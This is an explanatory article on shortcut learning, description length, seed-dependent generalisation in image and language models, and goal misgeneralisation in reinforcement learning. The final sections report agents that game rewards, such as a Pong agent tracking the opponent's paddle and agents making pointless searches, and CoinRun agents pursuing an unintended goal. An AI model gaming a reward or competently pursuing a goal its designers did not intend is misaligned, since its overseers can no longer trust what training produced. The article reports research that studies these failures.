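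A rule that predicts the labels makes the message shorter. If the rule gives the correct label a probability $p$, a standard code sends that label in $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit when $p = 0.5$ and 0.15 bits when $p = 0.9$. This length is the cross-entropy loss, measured in bits. But the receiver also needs the rule, so the sender must describe it. The minimum description length principle is to choose the rule that minimizes the combined length of its own description and the encoded labels.

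Averaged over datasets of $N$ examples, the part of the total that depends on the choice of rule is

$$C = L + N d,$$

where $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and $d$ is the number of extra bits per label that it leaves, compared with the best possible prediction from the whole input. Suppose rule 1 is simpler and rule 2 is more accurate. Their totals are equal when

$$N^* = \frac{L_2 - L_1}{d_1 - d_2}.$$

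Rule 1 has the shorter total description length below this switching point, and rule 2 has the shorter one above it. The Bayesian posterior for random networks has a similar form. Taking $-\log_2$ of the posterior turns the prior into a fixed term, like $L$, and the chance of fitting the data into a term that grows with the number of examples.

An invented example with three rules shows how this works. A shortcut takes 200 bits to describe and leaves 0.4 extra bits per label. The robust rule, which the designer wants, takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.1. A third rule uses every cue in the training data, including ones that will be absent later, and takes 20,000 bits but leaves no extra bits. The table gives the total number of bits for each rule.

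| Examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Every cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 2,100 | 20,000 |
| 6,000 | 2,600 | 2,600 | 20,000 |
| 50,000 | 20,200 | 7,000 | 20,000 |
| 180,000 | 72,200 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 400,200 | 102,000 | 20,000 |

Between 6,000 and 180,000 examples, the robust rule gives the shortest total description of the data. More data therefore helps at first, because the description using the shortcut becomes too long, and later hurts, because it becomes worthwhile to learn cues that will not last.

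### Measuring a rule by how fast a network learns it

Applying the formula to real networks requires a value for $L$. Writing out all the weights would give far too large a number. Blier and Ollivier point out that a million weights at 32 bits each take up 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as are needed to send the labels of CIFAR-10 without a model.

Prequential coding sends the labels without sending the network's weights. The sender and receiver first agree on an untrained network and an exact training procedure, including the random seed. The sender encodes a first block of labels using the untrained network's predictions. Both then train the network on that block and use it to encode and decode the next one, repeating this until all the labels are sent. The receiver can then train the same final network. Blier and Ollivier sent the MNIST labels this way in 4,100 bits, about 2%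 of the original length, with a network that reached 99.5% test accuracy.

Those bits pay for both the labels and the rule. To isolate the rule, Marty and colleagues subtract what the same labels would cost under the final network:

$$L \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i) - \log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i)\big],$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction of a network trained only on the examples before the $i$th, and $p_N$ is the final network's. On a graph of the loss on new examples against the number of training examples, $L$ is the area between the curve and its final level. If a network guesses between two classes for 500 examples and then suddenly masters the rule, $L$ is about 500 bits.

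A rule is simple in this sense if the network learns it from few examples. This measure depends on the learner, unlike Lempel-Ziv complexity, which depends only on a function's outputs. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) had already used description length to compare candidate rules in networks that turn one sequence into another.

The subtraction is not rigorous. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that both totals are only upper bounds on the shortest possible descriptions, so their difference need not be a bound on anything. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the short description of the network can be decoded in a reasonable time. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) partly justifies the method by proving that, when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected difference is at least the description length of the trained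 weights, using a code based on how often the training procedure produces them. The proof does not cover rules that leave many labels unexplained, and upper bounds for two rules do not establish which rule is simpler.

### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested whether these costs predict which feature a network uses. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. Each image belonged to one of two environments. In the first, digits below 5 were green and the rest red, and in the second the colours were reversed. Some images also had a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels down the right-hand edge. Each environment had its own set of watermarks.

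In scenario A, there were no watermarks and 75% of the images came from the first environment. Colour therefore predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, leaving about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, while the digit always predicted it correctly. The theory predicts that the network will switch from colour to digit as the dataset grows.

In scenario B, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless for predicting the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels before colouring the images, so the digit predicted only 85% of them and left about 0.61 bits per label unexplained. A network could still get every label right by using the watermark to identify the environment and then reading the colour, but it would have to memorise 100 watermark patterns, 50 per environment. The theory predicts that the network will switch from the digit to this rule, which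 would fail on unfamiliar watermarks.

Marty and colleagues estimated the cost of each rule by shuffling every feature except the relevant one and training networks from scratch on datasets of increasing size. They also included partly learned rules, such as one that recognises only rough outlines of digits, because these have a smaller $L$ and a larger $d$. They then trained small fully connected networks on the original data. To measure how much these networks relied on each feature, they recorded accuracy on test images in which only that feature agreed with the label. They also recorded the fall in accuracy when they shuffled the feature across the test images. They defined the observed switching point as the dataset size at which the fall for one feature overtook the fall for the other.

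The networks switched in the predicted direction in both scenarios, at about the predicted dataset sizes. In scenario B, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate sizes and then declined, so extra data beyond that point made the networks less robust. Marty and colleagues repeated the comparison, varying how predictive the features were and the number of watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

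The predicted switches are abrupt because each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, but the real networks switched gradually, using both features around the switching point. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that features in real tasks are often partly predictive and hard to separate, so there may be no single dominant feature to predict.

It is also somewhat circular to call a rule simple because networks learn it quickly and then find that networks prefer simple rules. The experiment does show that learning curves for isolated features predict which feature a network chooses when they compete. But making such a prediction requires knowing the candidate features and being able to shuffle each of them, which the researchers could do because they had added the colours and watermarks themselves. It also takes so much training that they used only small networks and simple images.

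Because $L$ depends on the learner, different networks can have different switching points on the same dataset. Pretraining, for example, can make a complex feature easy to learn. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in transformers, which moved from a simple, generalising predictor to a complex, memorising one. Widening some layers reduced the penalty on complexity and favoured memorisation.

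### When both rules fit equally well

If two rules predict the training labels equally well, $d_1 - d_2$ is zero and there is no switching point. As in the Bayesian account, more photographs of birds on matching backgrounds then cannot change which rule the network learns, and only disambiguating examples can.

Suppose the robust rule is always right and the shortcut fails on a fraction $\epsilon$ of examples. The shortcut then leaves

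$$H(\epsilon) = -\epsilon \log_2 \epsilon - (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

extra bits per label. If the robust rule costs 1,800 bits more to describe, as in the invented example, the switching points are as follows.

| Shortcut fails on | Extra bits per label | Examples needed | Disambiguating examples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.811 | 2,200 | 555 |
| 5% | 0.286 | 6,300 | 314 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 22,300 | 223 |
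| 0.1% | 0.011 | 158,000 | 158 |
| 0% | 0 | no switch | none |

Each disambiguating example has more effect when such examples are rare, because a learner that relies on the shortcut is then more confident in its wrong answer. But even when they make up only 0.1% of the data, the network needs 158 of them to learn the better rule, because that rule must improve predictions enough to outweigh its added complexity.

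Memorising the exceptions does not save these bits, since listing which examples are exceptions takes about $N H(\epsilon)$ bits. The slab experiment of Shah and colleagues is a useful check on the compression account. For a tenth of their 40,000 examples, the linear feature carried no information about the label, so a network relying on it would still need about 4,000 bits to encode those labels. The networks relied on it anyway. The compression account can explain this only if learning a slab takes at least 4,000 bits more than learning the linear feature, which Shah and colleagues did not measure.

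LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, reach a similar conclusion by analysing gradient descent directly. In their data, the true label is the exclusive-or of two inputs, and a third input, the shortcut, matches the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. They train a network with one hidden layer on a fresh batch of examples at each step, so longer training also means more data. They prove that if $\lambda$ shrinks quickly enough as the number of inputs grows, the shortcut still dominates after the network has seen enough data to learn exclusive-or without the shortcut present. The network then predicts the shortcut's value on almost all examples, including almost all of those where it differs from the label.

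If $\lambda$ stays fixed, the true rule can catch up. LaBonte and Muthukumar show this for an idealised single unit. The shortcut's weight grows until the network's confidence in it matches its predictivity, $1 - \lambda$. The errors that remain then make the weight on the true rule grow exponentially, at the rate

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

The rate is about 0.40 when the shortcut fails on 10% of examples and 0.09 when it fails on 1%, so the true rule takes about four times as long to catch up in the second case. The rate approaches zero as $\lambda$ does. In simulations of whole networks, some units learned exclusive-or while others kept the shortcut, so a network can begin to use exclusive-or without losing the shortcut. This is consistent with the gradual transitions on coloured digits. The result for fixed $\lambda$ has not yet been fully proved.

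The same order can appear within a single training run. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks trained on coloured digits learn colour early and later rely mainly on the digit. Training on smaller batches also reduced their reliance on colour. The compression formula has no term for batch size, so it can explain this only if batch size changes how hard each feature is to learn.

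*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained language-model agents by reinforcement learning to decide when to use a search tool, and varied how reliably a tag in the prompt predicted that a task needed a search. When at least 80% of the tagged training examples needed one, the agents also made substantial use of search on tagged maths problems that did not. At 70% or below, this habit largely disappeared. One would expect such a sharp change if the same amount of training fell on different sides of the switching point at the two levels of predictivity, but the experiment did not measure the complexity of either rule.

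### More data or more varied data

Enlarging a dataset often adds many more examples of the same correlation. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot demonstrations, contains over a million episodes, but different groups recorded its parts, each with their own cameras, rooms and tasks. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three control models trained on this collection. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, which was a task from a different part of the collection.

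Xing and colleagues reproduced the problem with a real robot arm. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on one object filmed from one viewpoint and a second object filmed from another, so the viewpoint alone identified the task. When they swapped the viewpoints, the model succeeded only 20% of the time and scored 0.6 on a measure of following the viewpoint instead of the instruction. They then added demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints, and the score fell to 0 while the success rate rose to 75%. The new demonstrations never showed the first two objects from the swapped viewpoints, but with them in the training data, the viewpoint alone no longer identified the task.

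More varied training data does not help if the correlation remains. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. One model's success rate on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) more cleanly separated the effects of more data and more varied data. They trained image networks to recognise two properties, such as shape and colour, while leaving some combinations out of the training data. Adding images of combinations already in the training set did not improve accuracy on the missing ones, but adding new combinations did. They used the test data to choose the best version of each network, so poor model selection does not explain the failure to generalise.

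The number of examples can still matter when the data contain some useful variation. In a synthetic test in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 raised the score from 0.70 to 1.0. Making the training environments more different from one another raised the score from 0.20 to 1.0. These gains are not directly comparable because their starting points differ. Both fit the formula, in which greater variety can widen the gap per label and a larger sample multiplies that gap.

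The formula also assumes that training is long enough to find the rule it predicts. In the parity experiments, Paren found that more distinct examples could make transformers less accurate when the number of training steps was fixed. Their training accuracy was also low, so they were learning more slowly rather than fitting the data with a different rule. Increasing the number of steps in proportion to the dataset reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

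## Identical training runs that generalise differently

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models that score equally well on held-out examples but behave differently on other inputs. D'Amour and colleagues introduce the problem using an epidemic model with only two unknown parameters.

### Two epidemics with the same beginning

The model divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible, infected and recovered. If $S$ people are susceptible and $I$ are infected, the number of infected people changes at the rate

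$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts fix this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately.

If $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$, the growth rate is $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ a day. If $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$, it is $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$ a day, so the two forecasts agree until the supply of susceptible people begins to run down. Infections stop growing when $S/N$ has fallen to $1/(\beta D)$, and solving the equations gives the share of the population infected at that moment as

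$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}.$$

The product $\beta D$ is 2.5 for the first pair of values and 4 for the second, so infections peak at about 23% of the population in one forecast and 40% in the other.

D'Amour and colleagues fitted $\beta$ and $D$ by gradient descent to the early part of a simulated epidemic. The fitted values depended on the starting guess for $D$, and the peaks of some resulting forecasts differed by orders of magnitude. The simulated data came from exactly this model, so a wrong theory of the disease can't explain the errors. Epidemiologists use other evidence to reduce the ambiguity. Studies of infected patients help to fix $D$, and surveys of how often people meet help to fix $\beta$.

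Real data have a similar ambiguity when some features are almost copies of others, as many genetic variants are. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Each model used different representatives from the same clusters of near-duplicate variants. The models did about equally well on British participants like those in the training data, but their performance varied much more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two groups, which would be 1 if the models ranked in the same order on both, was only 0.135.

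### Retraining and stress-testing

Nobody can write down all the rules that a large network might learn, so D'Amour and colleagues sample them. They train the same network several times, changing only the seed or some other detail that should not matter, and confirm that the held-out scores are nearly equal. Then they apply stress tests, such as testing on images from a new source or comparing accuracy across groups of patients. If the stress-test scores vary much more than the held-out scores, and the held-out scores don't predict them, the pipeline is underspecified.

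Comparing training runs with different seeds can reveal underspecification but can't rule it out. In the slab experiments of Shah and colleagues, networks learned the same linear feature with every seed, although the slab features fitted the data just as well. Agreement between seeds may therefore reflect a strong inductive bias rather than a dataset that only one feature fits.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. They also took BiT, a larger network already pretrained on a much bigger collection of images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. The stress tests included ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, and corrupted copies of the ImageNet test photographs. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

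| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the standard deviation of accuracy across training runs was 0.11 points on standard images and 2.4 points on pixelated ones. A network's accuracy on standard images poorly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones, and networks that did well on one corruption did not reliably do well on another. The seed had little effect on accuracy when the corruption was a change in brightness. Pretraining on far more images made BiT more accurate on every test, but its accuracy still varied between runs, most of all when the contrast changed.

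Average accuracy also hides differences on individual images. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different answers on 16% of ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs. Part of this increase comes from the choice of classes rather than the unusual settings in ObjectNet's photographs. ObjectNet covers only 113 of the ImageNet classes, and the runs already disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet photographs in those classes. Both networks were also wrong on most ObjectNet photographs, which left more room for disagreement because they could give different wrong labels.

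One medical case is diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a diagnostic network, differing only in some of their starting weights, and tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of them gave equally trustworthy probabilities for all four familiar cameras but were inaccurate in different ways for the new one. A clinic that bought the new camera could not have told from the standard test which copy to use.

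D'Amour and colleagues ran a further test on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT first learns to fill in missing words in a large body of text, and users then fine-tune it on a smaller set of labelled examples. The researchers pretrained five copies from different seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times to decide which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The stress test used sentences whose wording settles the answer, and measured how much a model's probability for a profession, such as "doctor", changed with the pronoun's gender. Across professions, the correlation between this change and the actual share of women in the job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 among the models. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 between different kinds of model, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing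 the design.

A model's reliance on gender had almost no relation to its accuracy on the task, so a model could be accurate without relying on gender. Models that shared a pretraining seed tended to resemble one another, which means some of the difference was already present before fine-tuning.

### A hundred BERT models and one shortcut

The largest differences between runs appear in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a standard dataset for this task. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

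On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two models gave the same label to an average of 93.1% of the 9,815 test examples. All 100 models got the same 6,526 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test of whether models rely on shortcuts that work on most MNLI examples. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2% across models, while guessing would score 50%. Some models followed the shortcut every time, and even the best followed it about a third of the time.

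Performance was reasonably consistent across the models on five of the six main categories in HANS. It varied widely only on the sixth, where the two sentences share words but the first does not imply the second. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network with weak inductive biases can learn many different solutions about equally easily, so which one it learns depends on chance. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT and found that the pretraining seed also affects the result.

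### Separate regions of the loss surface

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether these models differ only by degrees or have settled into distinct solutions. They took the 100 models and blended them in pairs. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two models, the blends are

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

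They measured the loss of each blend on ordinary MNLI examples. If the loss stays low all the way from $\theta_B$ to $\theta_A$, the two models lie in the same basin, a connected low region of the loss surface. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that did best on the overlap examples in HANS with the five that did worst. Blending two good models or two bad ones raised the loss little, but blending a good one with a bad one produced a clear loss barrier. They then sorted all the models into two clusters by the height of these barriers, without using HANS data, and a model's cluster predicted its accuracy on the overlap examples well. Held-out examples can therefore help show which rule a model learned, even when accuracy on them does not, if there are other models to blend it with.

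The models in the better cluster took account of sentence structure, but they tended towards a different shortcut, treating a sentence as implying every complete clause inside it. This rule wrongly infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". The models that ignored word order did better on examples of this kind.

Juneja and colleagues followed models through fine-tuning on a second task, recognising questions that mean the same thing. Models near the border between clusters sometimes crossed into the larger one, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further from the other as training continued, so longer training would not have corrected them. The models in the two MNLI clusters are not exactly equivalent in-distribution, because the clusters also differ somewhat in their standard test scores, although the whole range is only 1.2 points.

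Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, examined where in the network this difference arises. They joined the lower layers of one BERT model to the upper layers of another and measured accuracy on MNLI. Joining a model that used sentence structure to one that ignored it barely lowered accuracy when the join was within the first three quarters of the layers. Later joins lowered accuracy significantly, but only when the two models were of different kinds. The two kinds of model thus seem to extract much the same information from a sentence but use it differently in the last layers.

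### How much of the variation is noise

Any test set is a finite sample, so two equally good models will rarely get the same score on it. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured how much of the difference between runs is due to this sampling luck by training a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the test set, more than the usual gap between the top two published methods.

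Jordan then divided the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half, so they had mostly been lucky. To estimate the real differences, let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. If a run's errors on different images are independent, like tosses of differently weighted coins, the variance of its error rate on $n$ images is

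$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed one was 0.149. Subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance leaves a real standard deviation of about 0.03 points. Jordan got nearly the same figure for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet.

Well-trained image networks therefore have almost the same accuracy on data from the training source. This supports one step of the retraining method, since D'Amour and colleagues need runs that are equivalent in-distribution. Their conclusion also requires the stress-test differences to be more than noise, and Jordan found that they are. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet classes, the real standard deviation in accuracy between runs was 0.257 points, almost eight times as large as on ordinary photographs. Jordan says the reason is unknown.

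The same reasoning applies to the pixelated photographs. With 50,000 test images and an average accuracy of 19.7%, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.18 points, but the observed standard deviation was 2.4 points. D'Amour and colleagues also tested whether accuracy varied more than it would if errors fell at random among the runs. For ResNet-50, random errors would often produce variation at least as large as that seen on standard ImageNet ($p = 0.2$), but would rarely do so on ObjectNet ($p = 0.002$).

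Noise is a more serious concern for small groups. In another medical case studied by D'Amour and colleagues, a network for diagnosing skin conditions, accuracy on some skin types varied noticeably between seeds. When they shuffled the skin-type labels, chance could easily explain the variation for three of the four types they tested. The fourth had a $p$-value of 0.03, but the probability of getting at least one value that low in four independent tests is about 11%. They describe these results as exploratory.

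The BERT results vary too much to be explained by independent errors. Even with only 100 sentence pairs, such errors would give a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points, but the results range from 0% to 66.2%. A run that misses one swapped sentence must therefore tend to miss the others. One would expect this if different runs had learned different rules, whereas independent errors would suggest that the runs share a rule and differ on borderline cases.

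Designers also cannot tune the seed in any meaningful way. Summers and Dinneen reported in 2021 that changing a single bit of one starting weight makes runs disagree as much as changing every source of randomness does. Jordan confirmed this, though the result depends on how long training lasts.

### Accuracy on the line

A different objection comes from comparisons of many kinds of model. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models on data from the training source and from elsewhere. They included convolutional networks, transformers and older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images. For many pairs of datasets, the two accuracies followed

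$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy elsewhere}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy in-distribution}) + b,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$, the probit function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the pair of datasets and hardly at all on the kind of model. The line explained 99.6% of the variance when models trained on ImageNet faced a newly collected version of its test set, and 98.4% when models trained on satellite images faced images from later years. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the line but not off it.

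Miller and colleagues also found exceptions where in-distribution accuracy did not predict accuracy elsewhere this well, so it can still matter which of several rules a model learns. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy in-distribution scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on a new hospital. The variation remained when they averaged the results for each kind of model over ten runs.

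Even where the line fits well, runs with different seeds can differ in out-of-distribution accuracy, because the line describes models that range from poor to excellent. Suppose the out-of-distribution accuracies are spread evenly over 60 points and each model lies about 2 points off the line. The line then explains almost 99% of the variance. But runs that differ only in their seed all sit at nearly the same place along the line, so almost all the difference between them comes from the 2 points of scatter, which the line does not explain.

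Two models can also have the same average accuracy while using different features. Suppose that in a new hospital, with two possible diagnoses, one feature gives the wrong answer for 10% of patients and a second feature gives the wrong answer for a different 10%. A model that uses only the first feature and a model that uses only the second both score 90%, so they fall on the same point on the line, but they disagree about 20% of the patients. Differences on rare inputs also have little effect on average accuracy. If swapped sentences made up 1% of a new source of text, the gap between 0% and 66.2% accuracy on them would change a model's overall accuracy by about two thirds of a percentage point.

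Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched test sets for subsets, hidden by such averages, on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. In one case, they trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from another hospital system. The correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the new X-rays was 0.86 over the whole test set, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total. Accuracy on the remaining quarter evidently varied enough between models to determine the overall trend. Patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs were more common in the subset, so a hospital that chose the model with the best average accuracy would have served many of them worse.

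A method that searches for an unfavourable subset might find one by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the images with some models and measuring the correlation with others. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the hardest images showed almost no correlation. The unfavourable subset ranged from 6% of a collection of sketches to half of a collection of online comments and about three quarters of the X-rays. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to make the correlation negative, because a model has to use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels.

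### Larger language models

Most of these experiments use networks that are small by current standards, and repeating the pretraining of a large language model is expensive. The broadest public collection is Pythia, a family of language models in several sizes with openly available weights. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added new seeds, bringing the total to ten complete pretraining runs for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

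Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across seeds for models of the same size. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and in both the training loss had jumped suddenly. But agreement between seeds on individual answers was only about 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) from early in training until the end. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the average loss of a 300-million-parameter model was similarly stable, varying by only about 0.008 between runs.

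Some abilities vary much more between seeds than average performance does. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on certain tasks, including tests of grammatical generalisation, some seeds produce a model that has the ability and others produce one that lacks it, with few in between. Larger models are more likely to succeed. An ability that seems to appear suddenly at a certain size may therefore have been possible in smaller models with different seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces such jumps in the Pythia models to the moment in training when a model learns which earlier words to combine for the task.

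*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) is the most detailed study of how a pretraining seed affects later learning. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines that connect cities. In each fine-tuning example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

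The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models reached 0.30. Selecting the tenth of models with the lowest loss would have missed all but two of them. The ordinary held-out test would not have identified them either, because the typical model scored 0.89 on it whether or not it could handle mixed examples.

Yang and Park attribute the difference to the internal map of the cities that each model forms during pretraining. To test this, they trained poor models to match the internal activity of a good one, and accuracy on the mixed test rose from about 0.07 to about 0.28. Training a poor model to match the good model's outputs had no such effect. Starting weights alone did not determine which models were good, because the good models' starting weights did no better than others when the data came in a different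 order.

In this experiment, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models near the border between success and failure. McCoy and colleagues, by contrast, got models that generalised very differently by fine-tuning a single pretrained BERT. The two results are compatible if that BERT was near such a border for word order, though neither study tests this.

Yang and Park repeated part of the work with Pythia. They fine-tuned the models on invented facts about which city each person lives in and which country each city is in, then asked which country a person lives in. The training data had not stated this for the people in the test. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten seeds at 160 million parameters, and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million, so the larger size did not remove the variation.

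Other evidence suggests that scale does make some behaviour more uniform. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. These probabilities became more similar early in training and then diverged. They slowly converged again in larger models but never did in smaller ones. But agreement was weakest on rare words and content words, and an average over ordinary text gives rare cases little weight.

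There is little evidence for models above this size. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models from three seeds to measure the effect of training on artificial data before ordinary text. The effect had the same direction for all three seeds in every category of practical task, but on a grammar test it ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. Van der Wal and colleagues also mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model by another group, which has not released the intermediate versions.

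Repeated fine-tuning takes less compute than repeated pretraining, but *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that even fine-tuning runs are rarely compared across several seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each of its models five times per dataset and found that harmful answers became more common in every case, but the size of the increase varied. One model with about a billion parameters scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness after fine-tuning on the same data, depending on the seed.

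In all of these studies, average scores are stable between seeds, but the answers behind them are less stable. The studies do not show whether models as large as today's leading chat systems still differ in the rules they learn, and Yang and Park say that the effect at larger scale is unknown. No one can yet reliably predict which runs will be good. Yang and Park's best early predictor, a simple classifier fitted to each model before fine-tuning, placed only 7 of the 15 good models in its top tenth.

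## Game-playing agents with two possible goals

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions, and the designer gives it a numerical reward for results such as finishing a level of a game. Training adjusts the agent's network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

A reward can constrain what a network learns even less than a label does, because it only scores the result instead of giving the right answer for each input. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes an example from the video game Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can get the maximum score by watching the paddle instead of the ball. Such an agent misses the ball if the opponent starts to play differently. *Spurious Tool Use* points out that an agent can also run an unnecessary search, ignore the result and still earn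 the reward for a correct answer.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both throughout training. The paper proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation if the agent remains competent, to distinguish it from a loss of competence.

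### A coin at the end of the level

Koch, Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later retitled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. They trained agents on 100,000 levels and then tested them with the coin at random positions. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

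An agent can pick up a coin without seeking it if the coin lies in its path, so the success rate needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A policy that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the trained agent's small advantage plausibly comes from avoiding obstacles. In one level, the trained agent, with the coin in view behind it, kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

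Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random position in 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. As this share rose, the agents skipped the coin less often. In an independent replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level also collected coins placed anywhere else, so the training levels need not cover every position.

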